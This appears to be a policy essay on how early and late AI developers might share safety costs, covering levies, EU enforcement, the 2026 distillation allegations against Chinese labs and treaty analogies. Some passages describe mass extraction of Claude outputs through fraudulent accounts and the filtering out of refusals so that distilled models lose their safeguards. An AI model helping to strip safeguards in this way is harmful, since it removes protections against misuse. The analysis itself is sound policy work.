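Suppose five late entrants would gain $30 million, $20 million, $12 million, $6 million and $2 million from a new safeguard, after the cost of applying it. At a price of $18 million, only two would buy it, and the inventor would receive $36 million. If the safeguard were free, all five would use it, but the inventor would receive nothing. If the law required each entrant to pay $7.2 million whether or not it used the safeguard, the inventor would still receive $36 million and all five would have a reason to adopt it.

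The compulsory charge spreads the safeguard more widely because a company cannot save money by refusing to use it. It is harsher on the two companies that gain only $6 million and $2 million, which would pay more than they get back. Splitting the $36 million in proportion to revenue would help those two if they were also the smallest, but a large company might gain little from the safeguard and still have to pay a lot.

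Pesticide data compensation charges companies for using existing safety studies without causing much of this problem. A competitor needs safety data before it can sell the product, so it must either pay for the existing studies or do its own. A charge for AI safety data would likewise do little harm to the spread of knowledge if the law required equivalent evidence from every developer. Without such a requirement, late entrants could avoid the charge by skipping the tests, and some already don't use safety research that is free.

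Early developers could instead offer their tests and tools free to any company that agreed to apply them and report the results. Chan and colleagues' data trust would attach similar conditions to its licences, such as audits and limits on how people can access a model, but it would also charge the royalty.

For example, an early developer that has built an automated monitor to catch attempts to make weapons could give it to a late entrant on condition that the entrant run it on all its traffic, fix serious failures within 30 days and let an outside evaluator check that it does both. The early developer would lose the licence fee. In return, it would face less risk of a disaster that damaged the whole industry and have less reason to worry that the entrant was saving money by leaving safeguards out.

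This exchange works only for what the early developer can still withhold, such as private test questions, warnings about new jailbreaks, or unreleased software. The developer would also need to trust the recipient not to leak them, so it might share a tool that detects attacks but keep the attacks private.

Free access to safety research would not pay for the next round of research, but it could be combined with a levy. Every developer would contribute to a fund according to its means, and any developer could use the results if it applied them properly. To enforce that condition, the fund would have to keep some results unpublished, which would make them harder for university researchers to check.

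The fund could also help the poorest developers pay to apply a safeguard, perhaps with computing credits, and stop if an evaluator found that they had switched it off. A rich company that did not want the safeguard would ignore this offer. If the method were already public, the fund could not withhold it from the company either, so only a legal requirement could make the company use it.

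## Can foreign and open-weight developers be bound?

A legal requirement works only on companies that a government can enforce it against. A late entrant may train its model in one country, sell access in a second and publish the weights for anyone to download, so no single government controls everything it does.

### What market-access rules can reach

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers with no office in Europe. The European Commission's guidelines count uploading weights to a public download site as placing a model on the market. A Chinese company that publishes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore has the same testing and reporting duties as OpenAI, and it must appoint a representative in the EU.

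Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine such a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. But a company with no staff, customers or assets in Europe may ignore the order.

A company that does sell in Europe will comply only while the market is worth more than the cost of complying. A lab that makes $8 million a year in profit from European customers will accept $5 million a year in extra safety costs to keep them, but it would do better to leave if the rules cost it $12 million. Governments that adopt the same rule can therefore demand more together than any of them could alone, because a lab that refuses would lose its profits in all of their markets.

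If a developer's licence clearly excludes Europe, the guidelines transfer the duties to any company that builds the model into a product and sells the product there. This makes European businesses careful about which models they use, but it does nothing about a criminal who downloads the model or an attack on Europe from outside.

Open weights are even harder to control. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the weights and run the model themselves. A government can bind the developer of an open-weight model before release, but afterwards it has to regulate everyone who has a copy.

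Governments could also control the use of very large models through cloud companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most users would have to rent computers in a data centre to run it. Governments could require cloud companies to refuse to run copies with their safeguards removed. This would not stop groups that have their own servers, or anyone using a model small enough to run without a data centre.

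### The distillation disputes

Some American developers say that Chinese rivals also distil their models, which means training a new model on the outputs, even though the American developers' terms of service forbid it. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and nobody objects to that.

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" (Liu 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*).

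Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. By September it had accused seven Chinese labs, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five of them. The figures cover periods of very different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare than totals.

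| Developer | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that Chinese firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. At the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

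The companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's allegations when Liu wrote. But a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

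The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has used the allegations to argue for limits on chip exports. In February it said that it had identified the labs with "high confidence" from internet addresses, account data and patterns of behaviour, and that other companies had seen similar activity. The agencies' advisory makes the general accusation more credible. But we can't tell from the number of exchanges how many a lab used in training, or how much they improved its model. Just Security concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which may be true even if engineering accounts for most of the gains.

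The most effective response so far may have been technical. In October Anthropic reported early results suggesting that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The safeguards could also block legitimate requests, though fewer than one in a thousand. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Anthropic is right that large-scale distillation needs many advanced chips, the restriction should make it harder.

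### Capability or safety?

Anthropic's February allegations suggest that the labs mostly wanted capability. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that MiniMax allegedly accounted for over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million, mostly about coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges also covered alignment, or making a model behave as its developer intends. Even if all of them were about alignment, they would make up less than 1 per cent of the total. In some, DeepSeek also asked for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, which would help a company satisfy Chinese censors but would not help prevent a catastrophe.

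A developer that distills another lab's model can still benefit from some of that lab's safety research by accident. Claude is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a model trained on its refusals may learn to refuse too. But a lab that wants only useful answers can filter the refusals out. Anthropic warns that distilled models may lack the original's safeguards. If they do, its complaint is mainly that rivals copy its capabilities without the safeguards.

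The leader also has a stronger claim against a developer that distills its model than against one that uses its published papers. Anyone who opens an account agrees to terms that forbid distillation, so distilling the model breaks a promise, and the leader can object without relying on the fair-play principle. American developers are in a weaker position when they object to copying in general. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that they have themselves been widely accused of training on data without permission.

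Taking capability from the leading developer can still affect the safety burden, because it shortens that developer's lead. Anthropic's current policy is to pause only if it has a significant lead, so a rival that catches up by distillation makes a pause less likely.

### What China has promised

Chinese developers have also made safety promises. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, to define levels of risk they would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below those levels. Two years later, neither Z.ai nor the French signatory Mistral had published a full framework, according to the Future of Life Institute.

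In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up risk-management teams, test their own models with simulated attacks before release, protect data and infrastructure, and support research on frontier safety. These commitments are more like good working practice than a limit, because they set no level of danger at which a company must stop.

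China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (September 2025) covers some of the same dangers as Western frameworks, including loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance that companies can ignore. China's binding rules mostly concern content. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments calls for a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern politics, discrimination and other harmful content.

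China can therefore make its developers test models and train them to refuse some requests. It could add questions about biological weapons to the same assessment without creating a new institution. But the Interim Measures exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a lab could publish weights for foreign users without the assessment. American and European governments worry most about those users, and China's current rules give it little reason to check the models they receive.

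### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The United Nations climate convention of 1992 had to bind countries that differed greatly in wealth and past emissions. It gave them "common but differentiated responsibilities". All had to help protect the climate, but developed countries had to take the lead.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this principle by setting binding targets only for a list of industrialised countries, which left out China and India. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would bind the United States without new commitments from developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China became the largest emitter in the following decade but still had no target. Under the Paris agreement of 2015, every country is supposed to set its own target, and rich countries are still supposed to do more and help pay for the others'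 efforts.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest a similar balance for AI, though they do not propose specific policies. They want leading developers and states to be held accountable, and safety requirements that do not unduly limit poorer countries' use of AI for development. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China similarly called for equal rights to develop and use AI, and for help to developing countries.

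One objection is that a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever trains it. Anthropic takes this view in its June 2026 framework and recommends that a regulator hold all covered models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards.

A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage whoever emits it, so the objection to differentiated duties can't rest on equal harm alone. But emissions add up, so a rich country can offset an extra million tonnes from a poor one by cutting a million more of its own. No amount of extra caution by OpenAI would offset the harm if a late entrant released a model that helped someone start an epidemic.

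Countries could therefore treat developers differently when deciding who pays for research, who submits to audits first and who gets free help, while requiring the same safeguards from everyone before release. Even then, Chinese developers would have a weak claim to lighter duties. Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies, and Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of $10 billion in early 2026. A list of "early" and "late" countries would also go out of date much faster than the Kyoto Protocol's did, since a late entrant can reach the frontier within a year.

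### Two bargains with latecomers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. The others promised never to acquire any and to accept international inspections. In return, these latecomers received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, help in developing it, and a promise that all parties would negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

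Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and far fewer have nuclear weapons today than many people feared in the 1960s. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Many members also complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm.

An AI version of the treaty that let the early developers keep their most capable models and forbade everyone else to build any would probably fail, because the late entrants are already too close behind. The treaty's other difficulty is that peaceful technology can have military uses. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Blomquist and colleagues note a similar problem in AI, where some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work.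 If a monitor has to understand biology well to catch weapons requests, sharing it with a rival also gives the rival a model that understands biology.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was meant to get every country to give up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Developing countries with low consumption got an extra ten years. From 1991, a fund paid for by richer countries covered the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined the protocol only after governments had agreed to create the fund. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Every country eventually joined, and production of the main chemicals has almost stopped.

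A fund would be easy to copy. If twenty late entrants each needed $5 million to apply a set of safeguards, the total would be $100 million, or half a per cent of the yearly revenue of a leader earning $20 billion. Delaying late entrants' duties could work for audits and paperwork, but not for safeguards. Open-weight models trail the leading models by less than a year, so even a two-year delay would let a late entrant release several dangerous models before its duties began.

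The Montreal Protocol also had two advantages that AI lacks. Industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals, whereas no company has a harmless substitute for a more capable model. Scientists could also detect violations by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Secret training runs can't be detected this way, so an AI agreement would need inspectors or records of who uses large numbers of chips.

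Leading developers and their governments have several things that late entrants want.

| What leaders could offer | What they could ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to buy or rent advanced chips | Testing before release, with outside checks | The buyer may find other chips |
| Permission to train on a leader's outputs | Safeguards as good as the leader's | It spreads capabilities faster |
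| Private tests, monitoring tools and warnings | Proof that the recipient uses them | The recipient may leak them |
| Money for safeguards | Access for an evaluator | Rich late entrants don't need it |
| Access to a large market | The same standard as local developers | It means little to a lab that gives its models away |

Chips look like the closest equivalent to nuclear fuel, but they may be becoming a weaker incentive. The Nvidia H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for it in November. Washington has also used chip limits to preserve its lead, so Beijing might doubt that safer behaviour would bring it better chips.

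Permission to distil Claude may become more valuable if Anthropic's new safeguards keep working. A late entrant that can no longer take Claude's outputs secretly might accept conditions in exchange for permission to use them. Those conditions would have to include keeping the weights of models with the most dangerous capabilities private.

### The US–China dialogue so far

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

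On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could spread safety knowledge to Chinese developers outside the Frontier Model Forum's private channel. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

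Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The agreement also concerns military use, and would not require developers such as Moonshot or Anthropic to test their models.

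The planned US-China incident channel depends on each country's domestic laws. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. California's incident reports go to the state, and no federal law requires such reports yet. The FRONTIER Act would require them, but not from developers below its compute threshold.

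Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support now. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).
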